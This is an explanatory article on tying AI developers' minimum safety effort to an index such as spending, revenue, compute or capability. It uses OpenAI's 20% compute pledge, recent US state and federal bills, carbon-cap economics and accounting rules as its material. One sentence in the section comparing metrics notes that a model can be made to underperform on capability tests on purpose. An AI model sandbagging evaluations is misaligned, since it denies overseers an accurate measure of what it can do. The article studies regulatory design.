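# Indexing AI safety obligations to spending, revenue, compute or measured capability

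## What it means to tie a safety obligation to an index

An indexed safety obligation requires an AI developer to do a minimum amount of safety work that rises and falls with some measured quantity. Indexing has long been used outside AI. Many governments, for example, raise pensions in line with prices so that pensions keep their value without a new law each year. For an AI developer, the quantity could be its spending on research and development, its revenue, its computing power ("compute") or the tested capability of its models. The safety work might be research into controlling AI systems, or tests for dangerous abilities before a release.

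### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of this kind came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

The words "to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, so compute secured later doesn't increase it. Many people took it to mean 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much larger promise. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the pledge is 20 units. If its total then triples every year (an invented rate, for easy arithmetic), those 20 units are 6.7% of the total after one year and about 2.2% after two. After four years they are about a quarter of one percent,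 and OpenAI could still be keeping its pledge in full. In general, if total compute grows by a factor of g each year, a pledge of a share p of the initial total falls to p/gᵗ of the total after t years.

It was also unclear how to spread the 20% over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first with most of it in the fourth year. With the same invented tripling, applied at the start of each new year, OpenAI would run 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, for a total of 4,000 unit-years. A fixed 20 units would come to 80 unit-years over the four years, or 2% of the total, and a fixed 5 units would come to 20, or 0.5%. Taking 20% of each year's compute would come to 800 unit-years, forty times the lowest of these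 figures.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute, however that share was interpreted, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

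Two months later, five US senators took up the dispute. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, they asked about dedicating 20% of the company's "computing resources" to safety research, omitting the words "to date". OpenAI answered that it would uphold its promise, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased as 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted that no less than a fifth of the computing resources would go towards safety work "across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

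Altman's version is looser than the original about whose work counts. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also tied the compute to aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on products like ChatGPT. Counting that product work towards the 20% seems hard to reconcile with the announcement. Altman's wording could also be read as pledging a share of current compute. If compute tripled each year for two years, that share would be nine times the amount fixed in 2023.

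There is good evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the compute it was promised. It is harder to say whether OpenAI as a whole broke the pledge, partly because its four years run until July 2027. An outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it has since gone to alignment, and which projects the company counted. The same questions apply to any published safety share, including Anthropic's reported share of compute.

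### The terms

The *safety floor* is the minimum safety effort a developer must make in a given period, measured in money, compute or staff time. The *index* is the measured quantity that the floor rises and falls with. The *rate* is how much the floor changes for each unit of the index, for example five cents for every dollar of research spending. The *schedule* is the function that converts the index into a floor, and it can rise in steps or continuously. A *trigger* is the value of some quantity above which a rule applies to a developer or model. *Gaming* means lowering the reported or actual index to reduce the floor while the risk stays the same.

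In these terms OpenAI's pledge had a percentage and no index. Once the date had fixed the quantity, nothing was left to move.

Discussions of AI rules often run together three separate matters: whom a rule covers, what kind of effort it requires of them, and what the amount of that effort follows. An invented rule shows the difference. Say that any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must spend on safety research, each year, at least 5% of what it spent on research and development the year before. (FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps in which people count *training compute*, the total computation used to train a model. 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.)

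Under this rule, training compute determines only which developers are covered. A covered developer must spend 5% of its research and development budget on safety research. With a budget of $2 billion, it must spend $100 million, and that amount stays the same if it trains a model ten times as large on the same budget. If its budget grows to $6 billion, it must spend $300 million, even if its models get no larger.

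A safety obligation should specify the kind of effort as carefully as the amount. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's pledge was about which teams' work counted, and a better index would not have settled that. If a rule leaves "safety research" undefined, a developer can comply by relabeling work it was going to do anyway. This isn't strictly gaming in the sense above, since the index and the floor don't change, but the effect on risk is much the same.

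### Two basic forms

The simplest indexed floor is a fixed share of a growing quantity:

F = kX

Here F is the floor, X the index and k the rate. If X doubles, F doubles, so the floor stays a constant share of the index however large the developer becomes. This makes sense if the safety work a developer needs to do grows roughly in proportion to X.

It may not. A model that can break into computer networks might need far more testing and guarding than its predecessor, while costing only a little more to build. The other form lets the share itself rise with the index:

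F = s(X) × R

R is a resource such as the developer's compute or its research budget, and s(X) is the share of it that must go to safety at a given value of the index. In an invented schedule, the share is 5% of compute when a developer's best model scores 150 on a capability test, and it rises by one percentage point for every five points of score. At 175 the share is 10%. If the developer's compute has meanwhile grown from 1,000 units to 3,000, the safety floor has risen from 50 units to 300, because compute has tripled and the share has doubled. An existing proposal of this type would require 25% of compute at a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

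The two forms differ most when resources and capability move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer finds a more efficient method, halves its compute and still builds a more capable model. With compute as the index, F = kX halves the floor even though the model is more dangerous. Under the other form, the share rises with the capability score, and a doubled share would keep the floor unchanged. However, the regulator then has to know R as well as X, and the developer has two numbers it could misreport instead of one.

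X and R can also be the same quantity. For example, a developer might owe 5% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $2 billion one, so doubling the budget would quadruple the floor from $50 million to $200 million.

### What laws and bills use in late 2026

Legislators already write several of these quantities into law. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, sets out the compute thresholds of the EU, California and New York. Illinois has since become one of three states with laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in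 the US House in July 2026, and in September LegiScan's page for the bill still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

| Law or bill | Quantity and threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute of 10²⁵ FLOP; the European Commission can also designate models below that by capability | Cybersecurity and reporting | In force |
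| California, SB 53 | Training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP; annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency reports with risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP; annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Much the same as California's | Enacted; in effect from January 1, 2027 |
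| Illinois, SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million | Core requirements in common with California and New York | Passed |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model on deployment; incident reports | Bill, in House committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI expenditure of at least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration | As above |
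| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and AI expenditure of at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier | As above |

Every threshold in the table is a trigger. Neither the laws nor the bill sets a safety floor in money, compute or staff time, so they have no floor that could rise with an index.

A fixed trigger covers more models as the industry grows. Sexton, drawing on Epoch AI, reports that only a handful of models were thought to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025 and that projections put the number at 239 by 2030. Total safety work across the industry may well rise as a result, but each developer's obligation stays the same.

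The FRONTIER Act comes nearest to a schedule, because its duties accumulate as a developer's spending grows, but it adds no duties above the top threshold. A developer that spends $10 billion over three years and one that spends $200 billion must both hire a verifier. The verifier would presumably charge the larger developer more, but the bill does not specify how much work the verifier must do. The fines are also flat. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum at $1 million per violation per day. A developer at the $10 billion threshold spends about $9 million a day on AI, so the fine for one continuing violation could equal up to 11% of its daily spending. For a developer that spends ten times as much, the maximum is 1.1%, a milder case of the shrinkage in OpenAI's pledge.

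Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must meet both the revenue test and the expenditure test, so a laboratory that had spent $15 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. "AI-related development expenditures" include spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just short of $1 billion could push itself into the next tier by doing more safety testing. Both tests also rely on past figures. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, criticised another bill of the same month, the AI Kill Switch Act, because its test of a model's past revenue would leave every new model uncovered on its first day, which he thinks is the most dangerous. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by counting the whole company's revenue and spending, so an established developer cannot drop a tier by launching a new product.

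The US House of Representatives text lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and expenditure thresholds but not lower them, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. The official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds. This is odd, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Every permitted change would release developers from duties, so an early complaint reported by thezvi, that a hostile regulator could use the thresholds against open-source developers, looks misplaced on the text as introduced. The EU has more room to adapt, because its AI Office can, as Sexton notes, adjust the compute threshold and define risky models by capability.

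If Congress passes the bill, the state triggers may no longer have any effect. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the bill's preemption clause targets. An earlier federal draft could have displaced the same three laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

A rule can also demand adequate safety without naming an amount, and adequacy would presumably get harder to reach as models became more dangerous. ARI argues that no law or proposal requires even this. The FRONTIER Act would go part of the way by having verifiers assess whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the sponsors' summary describes a duty to undergo the assessment, not a duty to pass it, and thezvi likewise found no requirement in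 the bill to bring catastrophic risk below some level. The bill orders the Under Secretary to write federal rules on when a developer must take corrective action, which could narrow that gap.

OpenAI has moved towards obligations that grow with capability, though so far only in proposals. In June 2026, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommended that Congress build on the three state laws and require periodic independent assessments of developers above specified capability thresholds, so capability is again a trigger. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds, which they would measure partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. What a developer had to demonstrate would then rise in steps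 with its models' capability. The proposal sets no amount of money, compute or staff time for any step, and as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, it does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

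## When following an index beats a fixed floor

A legislator adding a safety floor to one of these laws would have to either fix the amount in advance or let it follow an index. Environmental economists have studied a very similar choice between two ways of limiting carbon dioxide emissions. An absolute cap sets the number of tonnes a country may emit. An intensity cap sets the tonnes per unit of output, usually gross domestic product (GDP), so the permitted total rises and falls with the economy.

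### Absolute and intensity caps

Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute versus intensity-based emission caps*, argued that the two kinds of cap have identical effects if everyone knows the future. Suppose a country expects a GDP of 200 and emissions of 100 in ten years, and wants to bring those emissions down to 80. It can promise to emit no more than 80 units, or no more than 0.4 units per unit of GDP. If its forecast is right, it has to cut 20 units either way.

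The two caps require different cuts when the forecast is wrong. If the economy booms, with GDP at 240 and emissions heading for 120, the absolute cap requires a cut of 40, twice what the country planned, while the intensity cap rises to 96 and requires a cut of 24. In a slump, with GDP at 160 and emissions at 80, the absolute cap requires no cut and the intensity cap still requires 16. The intensity cap stays closer to the planned cut of 20 because emissions move with GDP in both cases. If GDP reached 240 while emissions stayed at 100, the intensity cap would reduce the cut from 20 to 4 for no good reason.

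The index has to move closely enough with the thing it stands in for. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed regulation*, compared fixed limits with limits proportional to an index, judging both against the limit that would have been best in hindsight. They used the coefficient of variation (CV), a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. The indexed limit does better if the CV of the index, divided by the CV of the best limit and then by the correlation between the index and the best limit, is below about two.

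Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song (2006), in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, derived a similar condition and applied it to real countries as if they had adopted caps decades earlier. One exercise used successive US Department of Energy forecasts for 2000 to find which cap would have kept the required cut closest to what a government had first expected. For cuts of less than about 30%, the absolute cap did better for the United States, Japan, Canada, China and Mexico. The intensity cap did better for Europe and the former Soviet Union.

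They also used historical records from 22 developed and 7 developing countries to test which cap would have kept the required cuts steadier over time. Intensity caps did better almost everywhere in the developing countries and usually in the developed ones. The main exception was the decade of high energy prices after 1974, when emissions and GDP stopped rising together in many rich countries.

The two exercises therefore lead to opposite recommendations for Mexico. Sue Wing and colleagues say such conflicts arise because emissions and GDP moved together over time much more than revisions to their forecasts did. This difference matters a great deal for AI, where spending, revenue, compute and capability have all been growing, so any two of them will be highly correlated over time. But an index is only worth having for growth that nobody foresaw, because legislators can deal with expected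 growth by writing a larger amount into the law for each later year.

### The correlation test

None of this work concerns AI. The application to safety floors that follows is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented.

Let N be the safety effort that the risk from a developer calls for in some future year, meaning the floor a regulator would choose if it fully understood the risk. Let X be the index in that year. Both are uncertain when legislators write the rule. A fixed floor equal to the mean of N is right on average, and its mismatch with N has a variance of sd(N)², where sd is the standard deviation. An indexed floor F = kX is also right on average if k is the mean of N divided by the mean of X. With ρ as the correlation between N and X, the variance of its mismatch is:

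Var(N − F) = sd(N)² + k² sd(X)² − 2kρ sd(N) sd(X)

The term k² sd(X)² is the movement that the index adds to the floor. The term 2kρ sd(N) sd(X) is the credit for moving in step with the need. Indexing reduces the mismatch only if the credit is larger than the added movement, which requires k sd(X) < 2ρ sd(N). Substituting for k gives the test:

ρ > CV(X) / (2 CV(N))

This rearranges Newell and Pizer's rule. Suppose the regulator expects the need to be $100 million, with a standard deviation of $60 million, so CV(N) is 0.6. The index is the developer's research budget, expected to be $2 billion, so the rate is 5%. If the budget's standard deviation is $2 billion, CV(X) is 1.0, and the budget's correlation with the need must exceed 0.83 for the index to beat a fixed floor. If the standard deviation is $1 billion, CV(X) is 0.5 and a correlation of 0.42 is enough. Above a CV(X) of 1.2, the index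 does worse than a fixed floor even with a perfect correlation.

A reasonably good correlation with risk is not enough to justify tying a floor to an index. Even with a correlation of 0.7, which would be high in most social science, the volatile budget is a worse guide than a fixed floor.

The regulator can relax the standard by setting a lower rate. If it sets the floor at half the expected need, k halves and so does the required correlation, from 0.83 to 0.42 for the volatile budget. The floor then covers only half the need on average, and something else has to make up the difference.

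The test has three difficulties. One is that variance weights $10 million too much and $10 million too little equally, whereas most people worried about AI would mind the shortfall more. This probably doesn't change which floor ranks higher. A regulator who fears shortfalls can add a margin to either kind of floor, and if the mismatches under the two rules have distributions of roughly the same shape, the rule with the smaller spread needs the smaller margin.

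The test also only makes sense for quantities with a true zero. Zero dollars means no spending, but a capability score such as the ECI has no natural zero. Epoch AI could add 100 points to every score without changing what any of them means, yet CV(X) would fall sharply. Under F = kX, a rise in score from 150 to 175 would lift the floor by only 17%, however much the risk had changed. A score therefore needs a schedule that converts it into money or a share of resources.

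The worst problem is that nobody can observe N. Statisticians can eventually measure a country's emissions, but even in 2035 nobody will know how much safety work the models of 2027 needed, since a year without disaster may just have been lucky. So the test can't certify an index, but it can show what somebody has to believe to propose one.

### Following an index part of the way

A floor doesn't have to follow its index fully or not at all. Ellerman and Sue Wing proposed blending an absolute cap with an intensity cap, and the equivalent for a safety floor is a fixed amount plus a gentler slope:

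F = mean(N) + b × (X − mean(X))

The mismatch varies least when b = ρ × sd(N)/sd(X). Its variance is then (1 − ρ²) times the variance under a fixed floor, which is lower whenever the correlation isn't zero. If the correlation is negative, b is negative too, and the floor should fall as the index rises. For the volatile budget and a correlation of 0.7, b is 2.1%, so the developer owes $58 million plus 2.1% of its research budget. For the steadier budget, b is 4.2% and the fixed part is $16 million.

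| Rule, with a correlation of 0.7 | Typical mismatch, volatile budget | Typical mismatch, steadier budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor of $100 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 5% of research budget | $72 million | $44 million |
| Fixed amount plus best slope | $43 million | $43 million |

An index beats a fixed floor at any slope b between zero and twice the best one, so the regulator doesn't have to get b exactly right. Full indexing therefore does worse than a fixed floor when k is more than twice the best slope, which is why the correlation test has a 2 in it.

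The best degree of indexing can vary widely. Using forecasts for 2000 and cuts of 5% to 25%, Sue Wing and colleagues found that the best cap would have followed 10% to 20% of an unexpected change in GDP for Japan, 20% to 50% for the United States, Canada, China and Mexico, and 70% to 90% for Europe.

Partial indexing helps little when the index is poor, though. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the typical mismatch by about 5%, which hardly seems worth the audits. The reduction is 29% at a correlation of 0.7 and 56% at 0.9.

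### Gaming

So far, the index has been something that regulated parties don't influence. Economists have objected since the 1980s that an intensity limit, which caps emissions per unit of output, rewards a factory for producing more, since each extra unit lets it emit more. Sue Wing and colleagues reply that the objection doesn't apply to a whole country, because no firm thinks about GDP when it decides how much to make.

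An AI developer can't use that defence, because it controls its own budget, sales and training runs. Under an indexed floor, each extra unit of the index adds k to the safety work it owes. It might respond by doing less of the indexed activity, in which case the risk may fall too. Or it might keep that activity unchanged and hide part of it.

Suppose it hides m units and thereby saves km. Hiding has costs as well, such as lawyers, awkward reorganisations and the chance of a fine. Let the expected cost be cm²/2, where a higher c means an index that is harder to game. The cost rises with the square of m because the easy tricks come first: relabeling a few ambiguous salaries is simple, but moving half a laboratory off the books is not. The developer goes on hiding until the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when cm = k. It therefore hides k/c units, and the floor falls short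 by:

k × (k/c) = k²/c

Doubling the rate quadruples the shortfall, because the developer hides twice as much and saves twice as much on each hidden unit. Suppose a developer with a $2 billion budget hides $200 million of it when the rate is 5%. The floor should be $100 million but is $10 million short. At 10%, the developer hides $400 million, and the floor should be $200 million but is $40 million short.

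In this example the higher rate still increases safety work, from $90 million to $160 million. But the amount owed peaks at $250 million, when the rate is 25% and the developer hides half its budget. Raising the rate further reduces the amount owed.

This is another reason to prefer a gentle slope. At 2.1%, the same developer would hide $84 million, which would lower the floor by less than $2 million. A fixed floor removes this incentive to hide money, although a developer can still try to stay below the trigger or relabel ordinary work as safety work.

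A regulator could recover the shortfall k²/c with a flat surcharge if every developer had the same c, because the shortfall doesn't depend on the size of the budget. But c will vary, so the surcharge would charge honest developers too much and those most skilled at hiding spending too little. It seems better to raise c through audits and penalties, since doubling c halves the shortfall. All of this assumes a continuous schedule. If the schedule has steps, a developer near the edge of a step can save a lot by hiding a small amount.

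### Four tests for an index

How well an index would work depends on how closely it correlates with risk, whether it changes before or after the risk does, how easy it is to measure, and how hard it is to game.

The test depends on the correlation between surprises in the index and surprises in the risk, for the reason Mexico illustrates. That correlation weakens with each step between the two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's loss (how badly it predicts text or other data), loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, compute's correlation with risk would be only 0.51, compared with 0.8 for capability. With CV(N) at 0.6, compute would then pass the test only if its CV were below about 0.61.

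Safety work takes time, so an index that reacts late leaves a gap while the risk is new. If the need doubles every year and the floor follows last year's index, the floor is always half of what it should be. A regulator can correct for this steady lag by doubling the rate, but not for a sudden jump. Official figures are often late as well. Sue Wing and colleagues put the usual delay for GDP and emissions data in rich countries at two years.

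Measurement error hurts an index by making it more variable and by weakening its correlation with the risk. The steadier budget, with a CV of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.7, passes the test comfortably. Random measurement errors as large as the budget's own variation would raise the CV to 0.71, which raises the required correlation to 0.59, and would lower the actual correlation to 0.49. The index would then fail, even though the connection between the real budget and the risk hadn't changed.

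The cost of gaming, c in the model, depends partly on the index and partly on who does the measuring. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite that law in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, and warn of "widespread null compliance" under such a design.

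### How three studies rank the metrics

Researchers have compared many of the candidates as triggers rather than as indexes. Heim and Koessler compared eleven metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. Six are relevant here, including *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before development? | Outsiders can verify it |
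|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

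Training compute ranks first in every column of Heim and Koessler's table except the most important one. They conclude that regulators should use compute first to find models worth a closer look, and then use capability to decide which precautions a developer must take. They are more critical of capability tests in their text than in their table. They describe capability as difficult to measure and the tests as easy to circumvent, since a developer can choose convenient tests or have its model underperform on purpose. Loss scores well in the table, which is relevant to OpenAI's proposal to measure capability partly by perplexity, because perplexity is loss on a different scale.

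Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare compute, capability and direct estimates of risk, and find that the measures closest to risk are the least reliable. Other industries do use risk directly. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and her co-authors think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for this, and that a limit on estimated risk could tempt companies to understate the risk. They would use risk estimates mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger which precautions. By the same logic, a regulator could use risk estimates to set the rate or schedule of a safety floor without indexing the floor to them.

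Bommasani and colleagues sort possible triggers into four families: properties of the developer, costs of building the model (including training compute), properties of the model, and impact on the world. They judge generic developer-level triggers, such as headcount, "generally undesirable", because a small company like DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They would not use training compute alone. Test results and downstream impact seem promising to them, but there is no agreement on which tests to trust, and developers may not know how people use their models, particularly when anyone can download the models.

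All three studies propose starting with compute and then relying on something closer to risk. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent conclusions would be, because Koessler co-wrote two of the studies, and Markus Anderljung, her co-author on risk thresholds, reviewed a draft of the California report.

Heim and Koessler disagree most clearly with Bommasani and colleagues about what an outsider can check. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as easier to check than capability, because a cloud provider can count a customer's computation without seeing the model's design. Bommasani and colleagues accept that whoever runs the computers may be able to verify compute, but note that checking it may require monitoring the developer's machines, whereas an outside party can potentially rerun a risk test. Cloud providers are less help when a developer owns its data centres, and outsiders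 can't rerun a test if the developer refuses them access to the model.

The number of users is also disputed. Heim and Koessler consider it easy to measure and hard to circumvent, while the California report doubts that developers of open models would know it. Heim and Koessler rate every metric by how hard it is to circumvent. The California report's three practical criteria are when a quantity becomes known, how measurable it is and whether outsiders can verify it. None of these covers circumvention, so a metric could do well on all three and still be easy to game legally.

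None of the studies settles which index a safety floor should follow. Heim and Koessler's eleven metrics include neither research spending nor revenue, and a metric that works well as a trigger can still work badly as an index. A trigger only has to put each model on the correct side of a line, so a metric that is off by a factor of three still classifies models far from the line correctly. The same error in an index would make the floor wrong by a factor of three for everyone.

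Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder a metric is, the cheaper to meet and more provisional its requirements should be. They would use compute thresholds to push companies to invest in understanding their models' risks, but not as the sole basis for the final safeguards. On that view, compute is easier to defend as the index for a floor on testing than for a floor on safeguards.

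## Research and development spending as the index

Heim and Koessler left research spending out of their comparison, and the California report raised concerns about triggers based on a company's general features. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the strongest case for using research spending in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one way to identify those developers.

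### The case for looking at the whole company

They argue that much of the danger has little to do with the properties of any single model. A foreign government could steal an algorithmic secret from a careless developer and use it to build a powerful model. An employee could sabotage a developer's internal safety systems. Dozens of small models running in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them took much compute to train. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can describe how to make a biological weapon. A rule based on examining models one at a time would miss most of these risks.

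To Ball and Ramakrishnan, AI developers seem more like banks than drug manufacturers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American regulators often supervise the bank itself.

Counting money also avoids some awkward definitions. Under a training-compute rule, someone has to decide whether to count failed training runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer pays for both, so both enter its research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that developers would decline to look for dangerous abilities in their models if finding them triggered the rules, but a developer can't reduce its spending that way.

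The paper's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models with broad abilities. The high threshold exempts startups and lets regulators concentrate their few experts on an estimated five to ten American firms. The spending test also partly answers the objection in the California report, since a supermarket chain with half a million staff does no covered research, but it doesn't solve the problem of a small company like DeepSeek.

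Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that problem. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies will still be necessary but may not be enough, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risk. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration and think a trigger combining spending with training compute is worth considering. They also accept that they could be wrong about how large a role company-level rules should have.

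They also propose a trigger rather than an index, and take no position on what covered developers should have to do. Using spending as an index also assumes that a developer spending ten times as much needs roughly ten times as much safety work. This is plausible for security and monitoring, because more staff and experiments mean more to protect and watch. It is less plausible for research into problems such as detecting deception, because a method that works could serve every model the developer builds. If both kinds of work matter, requiring a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with spending makes more sense than requiring a constant share of spending.

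### What counts as research expense

The US accounting standard ASC 730 defines research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as turning that knowledge into a new or significantly improved product. Companies must expense most of this spending when they incur it, including researchers' pay, rented computers, contractors and a reasonable share of overheads. Routine work to improve an existing product does not count as R&D. A developer that updates a released model every few weeks could plausibly classify that work as either R&D or routine improvement, and the rules, which date from the 1970s, give little guidance on which to choose.

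Under the international standard IAS 38, by contrast, a company must record development costs as an asset once a project meets certain conditions, such as technical feasibility, and then spread the cost over later years. A developer in Paris and one in San Francisco could therefore report different research expenses even if their costs were identical. Ball and Ramakrishnan's "covered" research matches neither standard, so a developer would have to keep a separate set of books for it.

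Computing is the largest cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. A developer's research expense can vary greatly depending on how it obtains its computing. The table takes a fixed quantity of computing, all used for research, and applies a 5% rate. The prices are invented.

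| How the developer obtains the computing | Research expense in the year | Floor at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rents it on a long contract | $1,000 million | $50 million |
| Rents it at short notice, at a 50% premium | $1,500 million | $75 million |
| Rents it from an investor at a 30% discount | $700 million | $35 million |
| Buys chips for $3 billion, writes them off over five years and pays $200 million a year to run them | $800 million | $40 million |
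| Does the same but writes them off over six years | $700 million | $35 million |
| Has a half-owned joint venture do the work | $0 | $0 |

The investor's discount might be part of a deal that also gives the investor cheap shares. Auditors should look for such deals, but the deals are hard to value when the two companies trade on terms nobody else gets. AI companies commonly buy computing power from their investors. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains. Citing leaked accounts, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and reports that close to half went to Microsoft, its investor and largest compute supplier.

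Cloud credits complicate this further. A developer that accepts credits as payment for shares should record an expense as it uses them, at whatever value the accountants gave them. If a cloud company gives credits away as a promotion, the developer pays nothing, and the work done with them may not appear in its research expense at all.

A developer records the chips it buys as an asset, and only each year's depreciation counts as research expense. Management estimates how long the chips will last, so a longer estimate lowers the floor without any change in the research. Leases can have a similar effect, because under US rules, if a lease is close enough to a purchase, the developer reports part of its cost as interest instead of research expense.

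The joint venture produces the most extreme result. A company that owns half of a venture without controlling it normally reports only its share of the venture's profit or loss, on a single line, so none of the venture's research spending appears in the company's research expense. A rule would have to add back a share of that spending or count the venture itself as a developer.

Stock pay is simpler in principle, because US rules put a researcher's shares in the same line as the researcher's salary. But many companies publish "adjusted" results as well. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of $1,618 million. The adjusted figures exclude stock pay and non-cash charitable donations, according to the research firm Sacra, and these account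 for most or all of the $2.3 billion difference. Only some of that difference belongs to research, but a rule based on adjusted figures would let a developer lower its floor by paying researchers in shares.

The official figures have a different flaw, since they can jump even when a company does no extra research. Private companies often grant shares that employees keep only if the company lists or is bought. A company can then record the expense for several years of work in the quarter it lists, which would sharply raise the floor.

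### Anthropic's accounts

A spending index should be easiest to apply to a company that makes little besides AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing, is therefore a useful test.

Press coverage gives a rough range for Anthropic's research expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, all of which it places under research expense. That figure is the minimum. For the maximum, revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion imply total costs of $16.98 billion. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and about $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing leaves about $11.5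 billion for research and everything else.

So research expense for the half-year was between $6 billion and $11.5 billion, and a 5% floor would have been between $300 million and $575 million. These bounds are calculated from the published figures, and Anthropic does not report them itself.

Compute is the hardest part of R&D spending to check. Anthropic runs it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, Tom's Hardware reports, does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. If Anthropic changed its method and moved 10% of the half-year's compute bill, or $895 million, from research to serving, a floor set at 5% of R&D spending would fall by $45 million, even though the data centres would be doing the same work.

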